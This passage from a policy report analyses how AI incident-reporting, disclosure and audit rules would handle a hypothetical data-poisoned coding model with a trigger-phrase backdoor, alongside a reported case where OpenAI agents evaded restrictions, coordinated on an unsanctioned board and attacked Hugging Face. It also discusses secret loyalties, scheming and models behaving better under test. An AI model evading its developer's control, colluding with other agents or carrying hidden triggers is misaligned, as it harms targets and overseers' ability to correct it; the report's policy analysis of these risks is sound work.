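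The attack caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, so Arnold and Llerena examine only the category on deception. They find each part of it uncertain:

- **Deception.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **The exception for evaluations.** OpenAI designed the test to provoke cyberattacks on a specific task in a controlled environment. It doesn't appear to have designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception arguably doesn't apply.
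- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because the actual harm was so far from mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. On the last point, California could make a stronger case than they suggest. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that carry out unsupervised cyberattacks or evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The category also depends on how much the risk has increased, so the small amount of actual damage doesn't settle whether the incident qualifies.

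Later findings may strengthen the argument about deception. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These facts came out more than a month after the breach. If OpenAI had needed them to decide whether to report, it could have missed a 15-day deadline while still investigating.

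State attorneys general later opened investigations. An investigation can obtain far more information than the short statement SB 53 requires, but officials must first learn of the incident. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. Nobody is likely to notice a dormant backdoor that way, so if the developer in the invented case said nothing, an attorney general would have little reason to investigate.

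Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected events that reveal a failure of safety or security, even if nobody has been harmed. Their proposal would probably cover the poisoned coding model, since the developer's data filters had failed. To limit the burden of reporting, they suggest brief initial notices, periodic reports for less urgent events, and permission to combine and anonymise reports. Anonymised figures could help a legislature see how common poisoning is, but they wouldn't help the local firm, which needs to know whether its own model is affected.

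### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
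- serious harm to property or the environment.

The hypothetical backdoor hasn't caused any of these results, so the developer probably has no duty to report it yet. That would change if an attacker used a flaw in code the model wrote to disable a power station, because the definition includes indirect harm. But the station's operator may not know which model wrote the code, and the developer may never learn of the connection.

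Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the theft of weights. It is 10 days if someone has died and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

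In the hypothetical case, the AI Office's best argument for requiring a report is that the backdoor falls under the five-day category. Someone deliberately and successfully poisoned a commercial model, which could reasonably count as a cyberattack on the developer. The developer could reply that nobody broke into its systems, because its own software had collected the poisoned pages from the public web. A cautious signatory would report the backdoor, but a less cautious one could interpret the Code as allowing it to stay silent.

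Article 53 of the Act may be more useful to customers. It requires developers to keep their documentation up to date so that firms building on a model can understand its capabilities and limitations. A trigger that makes a coding model write insecure code is surely an important limitation, so the developer arguably has to tell the local firm about it. But the article sets no deadline for such a warning, and it exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from this duty.

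### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover weights?

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

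The act describes software as "computer code", and weights are numbers that code uses in its calculations. Whether the act covers them probably depends on how the developer supplies the model:

- **Inside an installed program.** If the developer sells a coding program that includes the model, the whole program is a product under the act. A flaw in the weights is then quite clearly a flaw in the product.
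- **Through a website.** A service that people use only online generally falls outside the act. It can fall within the act if a product depends on it and the same manufacturer is responsible for both.
- **As a separate weights file.** This is the hardest case. A regulator could treat the file as a software component, while the developer could argue that it contains no code. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the act.

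Even if the act covers the model, the manufacturer must report a vulnerability only if someone is "actively exploiting" it. That standard requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. The developer in the invented case has no such evidence. A developer that hosts its model could search its stored prompts for the trigger phrase, but one that has published the weights can't see what people type into their own copies. That developer would depend on reports from users, who don't know what phrase to look for.

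The reporting duty concerns weaknesses in the product. A regulator could also argue that the attacker exploited a weakness on the day the developer trained on the poisoned pages, but that weakness would be in the developer's data collection.

The rule on severe incidents may fit better. A manufacturer must report an incident that affects the security of its product if, for example, the incident has led, or could lead, to malicious code in users' systems. A successful poisoning attack on a coding model could meet this test, although someone would have to decide whether code with deliberate security holes counts as malicious. The first two reports have the same deadlines as under the other rule, and the final report is due a month after the second.

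The act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited flaw or severe incident, and about any steps users can take. If the hypothetical backdoor counted as either, the local firm would get a warning that California's law doesn't require. The firm may also have duties as a manufacturer if it sells a program that contains the model.

### Seventy-two hours for the poison, seven days for the backdoor

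The clearest duty to report a backdoor is in Senate bill S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026. It would require contractors that develop or provide frontier models for the Pentagon to report several kinds of incident, even if they caused no harm.

The developer of the poisoned coding model would have to consider two of these categories. One covers poisoned training data and has a 72-hour limit. The other covers the discovery of a "backdoor" that could let someone misuse or degrade a model, and has a seven-day limit.

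The 72-hour limit applies once the developer knows that poisoned pages created the trigger. If it finds the trigger first and doesn't know the cause, it has seven days, and later learning that the data was poisoned would start the 72-hour period. Developers will probably find the trigger first, because a test can expose bad behaviour long before anyone traces it to particular documents. The difference between the limits gives a contractor a small incentive to put off looking for the cause. Congress could remove the incentive by setting a single 72-hour limit for a first notice and allowing more time for the explanation.

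The reports would contain much more than California's. A contractor would have to identify the affected model, describe how the attacker compromised it, state whether anyone had poisoned the data or altered the weights, and assess the effect on military missions. It could leave out facts it didn't yet know and supply them later.

S. 4656 would send each report to several offices, including the NSA's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command. Both would need to know about a backdoor to protect military systems, but Cyber Command also carries out attacks and the NSA gathers foreign intelligence. Critics of China's vulnerability rules worry about this same combination of roles. The bill requires procedures to protect sensitive reports but doesn't require the Pentagon to warn civilian users of the same model, so the council might not be told.

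### A wider duty to tell the Commerce Department

Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft *AI Incident Reporting Act*, dated 23 June 2026, would apply beyond defence. It would let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers pose significant risks. Those developers would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one had occurred.

The list doesn't mention backdoors or data poisoning. The closest item is evidence that weights have been "materially compromised". Poisoned weights are compromised in the ordinary sense, but the phrase appears among provisions on theft, so a developer could read it more narrowly. Another category covers models that try to deceive their operators, which raises the same difficulty as California's rule on deception. The Secretary could resolve this by adding backdoors to the list through regulation.

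The draft would apply more easily to the Hugging Face breach. It covers attempts to get unauthorised access to systems, and exempts only behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the breach within a week if the Secretary had designated its models.

The draft also covers near misses, when serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it. This is sensible, because a developer can learn as much from an attack that failed by chance as from one that succeeded. The near-miss provision wouldn't necessarily cover the coding model, because the harm avoided must be of a type already on the list.

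Developers could face fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to comply. If they did report, nobody could use the report as evidence against them in court, and governments could use it to bring an enforcement action only under the reporting law itself. These terms would give developers less reason to hide a backdoor. A victim could still sue with evidence obtained elsewhere, but that evidence might be hard to get if the best account of the poisoning was in a protected report.

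### The Pentagon's own reporting programme

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a central Pentagon programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that could, among other things, compromise a system's integrity or cause unauthorised behaviour. The invented backdoor fits this definition well, so the programme would cover it even before it did any damage.

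An official would decide whether each problem needed a response from a local unit, a single programme or the whole department. For a department-wide problem, the Pentagon would have to confirm that the planned fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. None of the other reporting rules in the table includes this step. Confirming that a backdoor had been fixed would be difficult, because the people checking might know only one of several phrases that activate it.

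The draft requires "prompt" reporting but doesn't specify a number of days or who must report. It permits contractors and their subcontractors to report in good faith without retaliation from the Pentagon, which suggests that the duty might fall only on the department's own staff. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's summary, also calls the details vague.

The full committee approved its version of the defence bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* describes negotiations over the House and Senate versions. Huber wrote on 28 November that Congress was still working on the final act (*Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). No agreed text appears to have come out by 4 December,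 so it isn't clear whether section 1501 or any part of S. 4656 will survive.

### When an outsider finds the trigger

If a university researcher, rather than the developer, discovers the phrase, the laws above don't require the researcher to tell anyone. The usual practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before making the flaw public.

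Many AI companies aren't prepared to receive a report of a backdoor. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 per cent offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. The companies generally accepted reports about access to data and the copying of models, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

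Because of those exclusions, staff might close a researcher's report that "this phrase makes the model write bad code" as a complaint about an ordinary mistake or a jailbreak, without asking whether someone planted the behaviour. The study measured written policies, so it can't show how often this happens. Some companies may ignore reports despite having a good policy, or respond well to an email despite having no formal channel.

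The researcher could also request an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list that gives each known software flaw a number. Security teams use these numbers to check whether their own systems are affected. The catalogue has precedents for both AI flaws and backdoors. A 2019 entry concerns a machine-learning email filter that outsiders could copy by studying its scores, and a 2024 entry concerns a backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The catalogue's rules don't allow a request to be rejected just because the technology is AI.

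Even so, there appears to be no settled practice for backdoors in weights. A developer may be responsible for assigning CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, and could decide that strange model behaviour isn't a vulnerability. Affected copies are also hard to identify, because a CVE entry normally lists product names and versions, while modified copies of an open-weight model may have new names. The council's security team could search for its assistant's name and find nothing, unless the local firm had recorded the base model in an AI bill of materials.

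Legal risk may discourage researchers from looking for backdoors. They can usually test an open-weight model on their own computers, subject to its licence. If the model is hosted, the company's terms may forbid attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and the company can close a researcher's account. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a prosecutor could dispute whether a search for biased or disloyal behaviour counts as security research.

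In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. SB 53 gives certain employees of AI developers a channel to report concerns, and section 1501 would protect people who work for the Pentagon or its contractors. The university researcher belongs to neither group and would have to rely on whatever the company promises in its own policy.

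### When to publish the trigger

If the developer hosts every copy of its model, it can replace the model first and publish the trigger afterwards. Customers still need to be warned quickly, because replacing the model doesn't fix the insecure code it has already written. The developer could tell them the affected dates and versions and the kind of security hole to look for without revealing the trigger.

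The choice is harder for an open-weight model, because publishing the trigger phrase lets anyone use it against copies that haven't been updated, while withholding it prevents the people running those copies from blocking it. Blocking works well if the phrase is a meaningless string of characters, but badly if it consists of ordinary words. For example, a filter that rejected every prompt containing "defence ministry" would stop a defence ministry from using a coding model for legitimate work.

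Secrecy also offers limited protection, since the original attacker already knows the trigger. Other attackers who learn that a backdoor exists could search for a fixed trigger phrase with a scanner like Microsoft's. Secrecy would therefore mainly protect users from people with little skill or patience.

For an open-weight model, the developer should therefore announce immediately that a backdoor exists and publish the hashes of the affected files. It could share the trigger privately with hosting sites, cybersecurity agencies and the largest users, then publish it after a short, fixed period. Small users would remain exposed for longer, but they could at least stop using the model. No current law clearly requires the developer to do this. The council could get some protection by requiring the local firm, in their contract, to pass on any warning about the base model within a day.

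## Do required audits look for hidden behaviour?

No law in the United States or the EU requires an outside auditor to search a model for hidden behaviour. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but the auditors will check whether a developer followed its safety plan and related rules. The outsiders with the best chance of finding a planted objective are evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to give internal access.

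People use the word "audit" for two different jobs. A model evaluator tests the model itself. A compliance auditor checks that the developer did what its safety plan promised, such as scanning every new model for backdoors. A compliance auditor can do this perfectly and still approve a company whose scanner missed a backdoor.

A model evaluator also needs enough access. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, only the teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective.

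| Scheme | Status on 4 December 2026 | What the outsider checks | Access to weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Adopted, audits from 1 January 2028 | The developer's compliance | Only if "reasonably necessary" for the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Adopted, auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Internal controls | No right of access |
| California SB 813 | Adopted, criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Risks of a model, if a company asks | No right of access |
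| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The model, for systemic risks | "Adequate" access, which can include both |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Whether the company's controls work | Not specified |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, under way at Anthropic and agreed at OpenAI | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

### What Illinois auditors will check

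Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that its annual audit goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later. The law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

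Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that predates the signed act, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which are the plans that developers publish for managing catastrophic risks. A framework has to describe the developer's approach to 10 subjects. These include protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by people inside or outside the company, but they don't include testing for backdoors.

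The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its own premises and take no copies. An auditor could ask for the weights, but the developer could reply that they aren't needed to check whether it followed a written plan.

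This kind of audit could still catch some tampering. If an engineer secretly replaced a finished model's weights with a version loyal to him, an auditor who compared the access logs with the framework's rules might notice the unapproved change. But if the engineer's job included editing training data and he added poisoned examples there instead, the logs would look normal. The auditor would not be required to examine the model, and so would probably miss the loyalty.

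The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report describes any material deviations from the rules and recommends improvements. The developer can redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. State officials can request the report, but the bill lets the developer redact the officials' copy too.

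A developer doesn't have to withdraw or repair a model after a bad audit report. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The published findings may worry a developer more than the penalty, particularly if customers read them.

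### California's register of auditors

California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. The first, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" from 2029 unless they register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which makes it a compliance audit, as in Illinois.

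To register, an auditor must describe its services, methods and any accreditations, but doesn't have to pass an examination. It must assign people with the necessary skills and may not audit its own work. It also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company, had a significant role in the audited work during the previous 12 months. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards on independence and reporting instead.

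The auditor's report must list what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in their access, which would be valuable in any search for backdoors. For example, an auditor who had never seen the model's weights would have to say so if the weights mattered to the audit. However, the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

SB 813 is closer to the second kind of audit. It directs the same agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must have expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one of these organisations.

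According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the law defined a covered audit as either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment of a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final law dropped the second option. A verification organisation can still examine a model's weights, but only if the developer agrees.

The law offers developers a modest reason to take part. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, an audit under one of the agency's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A jury could give that evidence too much weight if the harm came from a backdoor the auditors never looked for. A verification organisation must report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and funding, rather than on what it found in particular models.

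### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

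Evaluators should get adequate access, time and information. Depending on the test, this can include the model's internal activity and relevant training data, which would give an evaluator much the same access as the successful teams in Anthropic's experiment. But the words "adequate" and "as appropriate" allow a developer to offer much less.

The choice of tests also affects whether an audit finds hidden behaviour. Of the four risks that every signatory must examine, loss of human control is the most closely related to hidden behaviour. An evaluator who studied that risk properly would look for hidden goals and might find a planted one, but would have less reason to look for a phrase that makes a model write insecure code.

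The developer sends the available outside reports to the Commission's AI Office and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must reduce the risk or hold the model back. The public may see only a summary.

### What the White House accord asks of an auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Each company promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors.

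The outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is mainly an audit of controls. Because those controls include monitoring a model's alignment during training, a thorough auditor could plant a harmless backdoor in a test copy of a model and see whether the company's monitoring caught it. A less thorough auditor could read the monitoring policy and confirm that someone receives the alerts.

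The accord permits both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. Its four clauses don't mention publication or access to weights. The auditor reports to the directors' committee, which is at least better than reporting to an executive who might have planted a flaw.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

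Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this. Outsiders have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have tried to poison its successor. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, which a test of the finished model can't reveal. A model may also behave better during a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

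All three points apply to planted objectives. An evaluator who is present during training can ask where a batch of examples came from and compare an early version of the model with a later one, while an evaluator who receives only the final version has to infer from it what happened during training.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This arrangement conflicts with a principle that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

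In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the non-profit METR. METR will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors in the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but says the agreements don't give the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller access.

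METR's team at Anthropic may have the best chance of finding a planted objective under any of these schemes, but "employee-like" is an imprecise description of its access. Many employees of an AI company can't open the weights of its newest model or browse all its training data. If METR gets only an ordinary employee's access, it could interview staff and read internal reports but might not be able to run a backdoor scanner.

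Evaluators also have to decide to look for hidden behaviour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they test the developer's own safety claims. It focuses on "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. A loyalty planted by an executive might not count, because the executive intended it. Many of the same tests might still reveal it, but under this proposal evaluators would test specifically for such a loyalty only if the developer had claimed that its model has none.

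### A dispute over publication and contact with staff

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One of those people said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

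Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

If an evaluator found a backdoor, the company's right to approve what gets published would be a serious weakness. The company would have good reason to keep the trigger confidential, but it could use the same power to remove the whole finding. Under OpenAI's rule on disclosing redactions, readers would at least know that something was missing.

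Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk. An executive would probably need help to plant a secret loyalty, so an interview with a worried engineer might reveal more than a scan of the weights. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whichever side is right, the episode could make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

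### Who would look for loyalty to the executive branch?

A government evaluator could avoid some of these problems, because it wouldn't need a company's money or its permission to publish. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think tank commentary, argues that the US government's evaluators have a different conflict of interest, because CAISI, the NSA and the testing teams at individual agencies are all part of the executive branch.

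The executive has good reason to look for models that favour their developer or a foreign government, but much less reason to look for ones that favour the president or a senior official. It also has power over AI companies through procurement, chip export licences, antitrust cases and security approvals. The Foundation notes that the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million.

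A company that depends on a regulator learns to anticipate what the regulator wants, so an official wouldn't need to order it to plant a loyalty in its model. The Foundation adds that an official who can inspect a model closely may also be able to influence how the company shapes it.

Hidden behaviour could affect Congress, whose offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. A model could give answers that each look reasonable on their own while always putting one policy option first when staff ask for ideas, or leaving out evidence that would embarrass the official they work for.

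This is an argument about incentives, and the Foundation gives no example of an administration planting a loyalty or asking for one. Its main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Lower courts found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic is better evidence that the government has leverage over AI companies, though that dispute was about restrictions Anthropic had publicly announced.

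The Foundation wants Congress to give the job to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), or to a new body similarly independent of the president. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models the government uses, including commercial ones, and would report to Congress and publish what it could. In the meantime, the Foundation wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models.

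The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could report a problem but probably couldn't order an agency to stop using a model. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the head of the GAO can't exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him. Congress would have to act on the report, and a majority from the president's party might not want to. The minority party would still have the findings, which is more than it gets from a classified evaluation.

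The Foundation also thinks companies would welcome such tests, because a company under pressure to insert a backdoor could truthfully reply that it can't do so without detection. That reply wouldn't be true with current methods, though a company might still hesitate to insert one if it knew a capable outsider would be looking.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and a new way in

The need for secrecy, one objection to proposals for outside evaluators, is a reason to withhold details but not to keep the whole process secret. An attacker would learn which triggers to avoid from a report that listed every one the testers tried, and some government models run on classified networks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, makes a similar point about the executive branch's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models,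 which it urges the president to release. A congressional evaluator could publish its methods in general terms and give the details to members and staff with security clearance.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. CNBC describes the main independent evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay for their work. A new congressional body would compete with the evaluators, CAISI and the AI companies for the same people. The companies may also worsen the shortage. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each team could cover only one company at a time.

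Deep access also creates a security risk. It can let someone steal a model's weights by copying them, or plant a backdoor by changing them. An evaluator who finds a trigger has a working attack until the developer repairs the model. An intelligence service that couldn't break into an AI company might find it much easier to break into a small non-profit that audits the company's models.

A developer can reduce these risks without limiting evaluators to prompting the model. Evaluators could study a copy of the model on the company's own computers, without permission to change the original or remove the weights. After the audit, the developer could check the model's hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. Companies are also considering having their own employees watch embedded evaluators. That would make theft harder, but it could discourage an engineer from telling an evaluator about an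 executive's interference.

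## How far do the rules trail the models?

The AI Act's clause on data poisoning will start to apply more than ten years after researchers demonstrated a backdoor in a neural network. Some other rules came sooner, but the earliest are voluntary or don't mention backdoors.

Researchers usually cite *BadNets*, which a team of three at New York University published in August 2017, as the first demonstration of a backdoor in an AI model. The team trained an image classifier to read American road signs. It worked normally, except that it mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. The backdoor partly survived when the team retrained the network on Swedish signs.

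| Instrument | Proposed | Adopted | Status on 4 December 2026 | Years from *BadNets* to application |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | In force since 15 August 2023 | 6.0 |
| UK code on AI cyber security | May 2024 | January 2025 | Voluntary | 7.4 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2023, during negotiations | June 2024 | In force since 2 August 2025 | 8.0 |
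| China's standard GB/T 45654 | May 2024 | April 2025 | Recommended, in effect since 1 November 2025 | 8.2 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 8.4 |
| China's measures on human-like AI | December 2025 | 2026 | In force since 15 July 2026 | 8.9 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 2022 | October 2024 | In force since 11 September 2026 | 9.1 |
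| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Final version March 2026 | Adopted, applies from 1 January 2027 | 9.4 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15, sensitive uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | Adopted, applies from 2 December 2027 | 10.3 |
| US defence act, section 1513 | 2025 | December 2025 | Adopted, no date for contractors' duties | Unknown |

Ignorance of the threat explains only part of the EU's delay. The Commission's April 2021 proposal already named data poisoning, less than four years after *BadNets* appeared. The law entered into force more than three years later. Companies then had two years to prepare for Article 15, and the Digital Omnibus added 16 months.

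### How much could models change in 1,218 days?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 15 first applies on 2 December 2027, 1,218 days later.

METR measures models by their "time horizon". It gives a model software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long human experts need for them. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that the model should complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019. At that rate:

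- 1,218 ÷ 196.5 = 6.2 doublings
- 2^6.2 ≈ 73.

By the time Article 15 applies, models would therefore complete tasks about 70 times as long as those they could complete when the Act entered into force. The rates METR calculated over more recent periods give much larger factors.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 1,218 days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 196.5 days | METR, since 2019 | 6.2 | about 70 times |
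| 130.8 days | METR, since 2023 | 9.3 | about 640 times |
| 4 months | METR's rate since 2023, rounded down | 10.0 | about 1,000 times |
| 88.6 days | METR, since 2024 | 13.7 | about 14,000 times |

Rounding 130.8 days down to four months raises the factor from 640 to 1,000, so a precise figure for 2027 would mean little.

The slowest rate already looks out of date. In its January results, METR estimated a horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Multiplying that by 73 gives about six hours in December 2027. But METR also estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, more than five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o may not have been the best model of its time on these tasks and METR corrected an error in its calculations in March.

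Newer measurements also point to fast progress, though they don't give a better estimate of the doubling time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

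Another METR study found that scores for Anthropic's models on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can't fully check this result because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

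### What the factor doesn't measure

A model that completes tasks 70 times as long isn't 70 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

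The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. Still, over 1,218 days, a 10 per cent change in the slowest rate would give a growth factor anywhere from 50 to 120.

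A bigger problem for the extrapolation may be that METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. By that measure, a 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own research would be a few hours at most. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do at work, and that the gap is widening. Still, the estimated success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast compared with any timetable in the first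 table.

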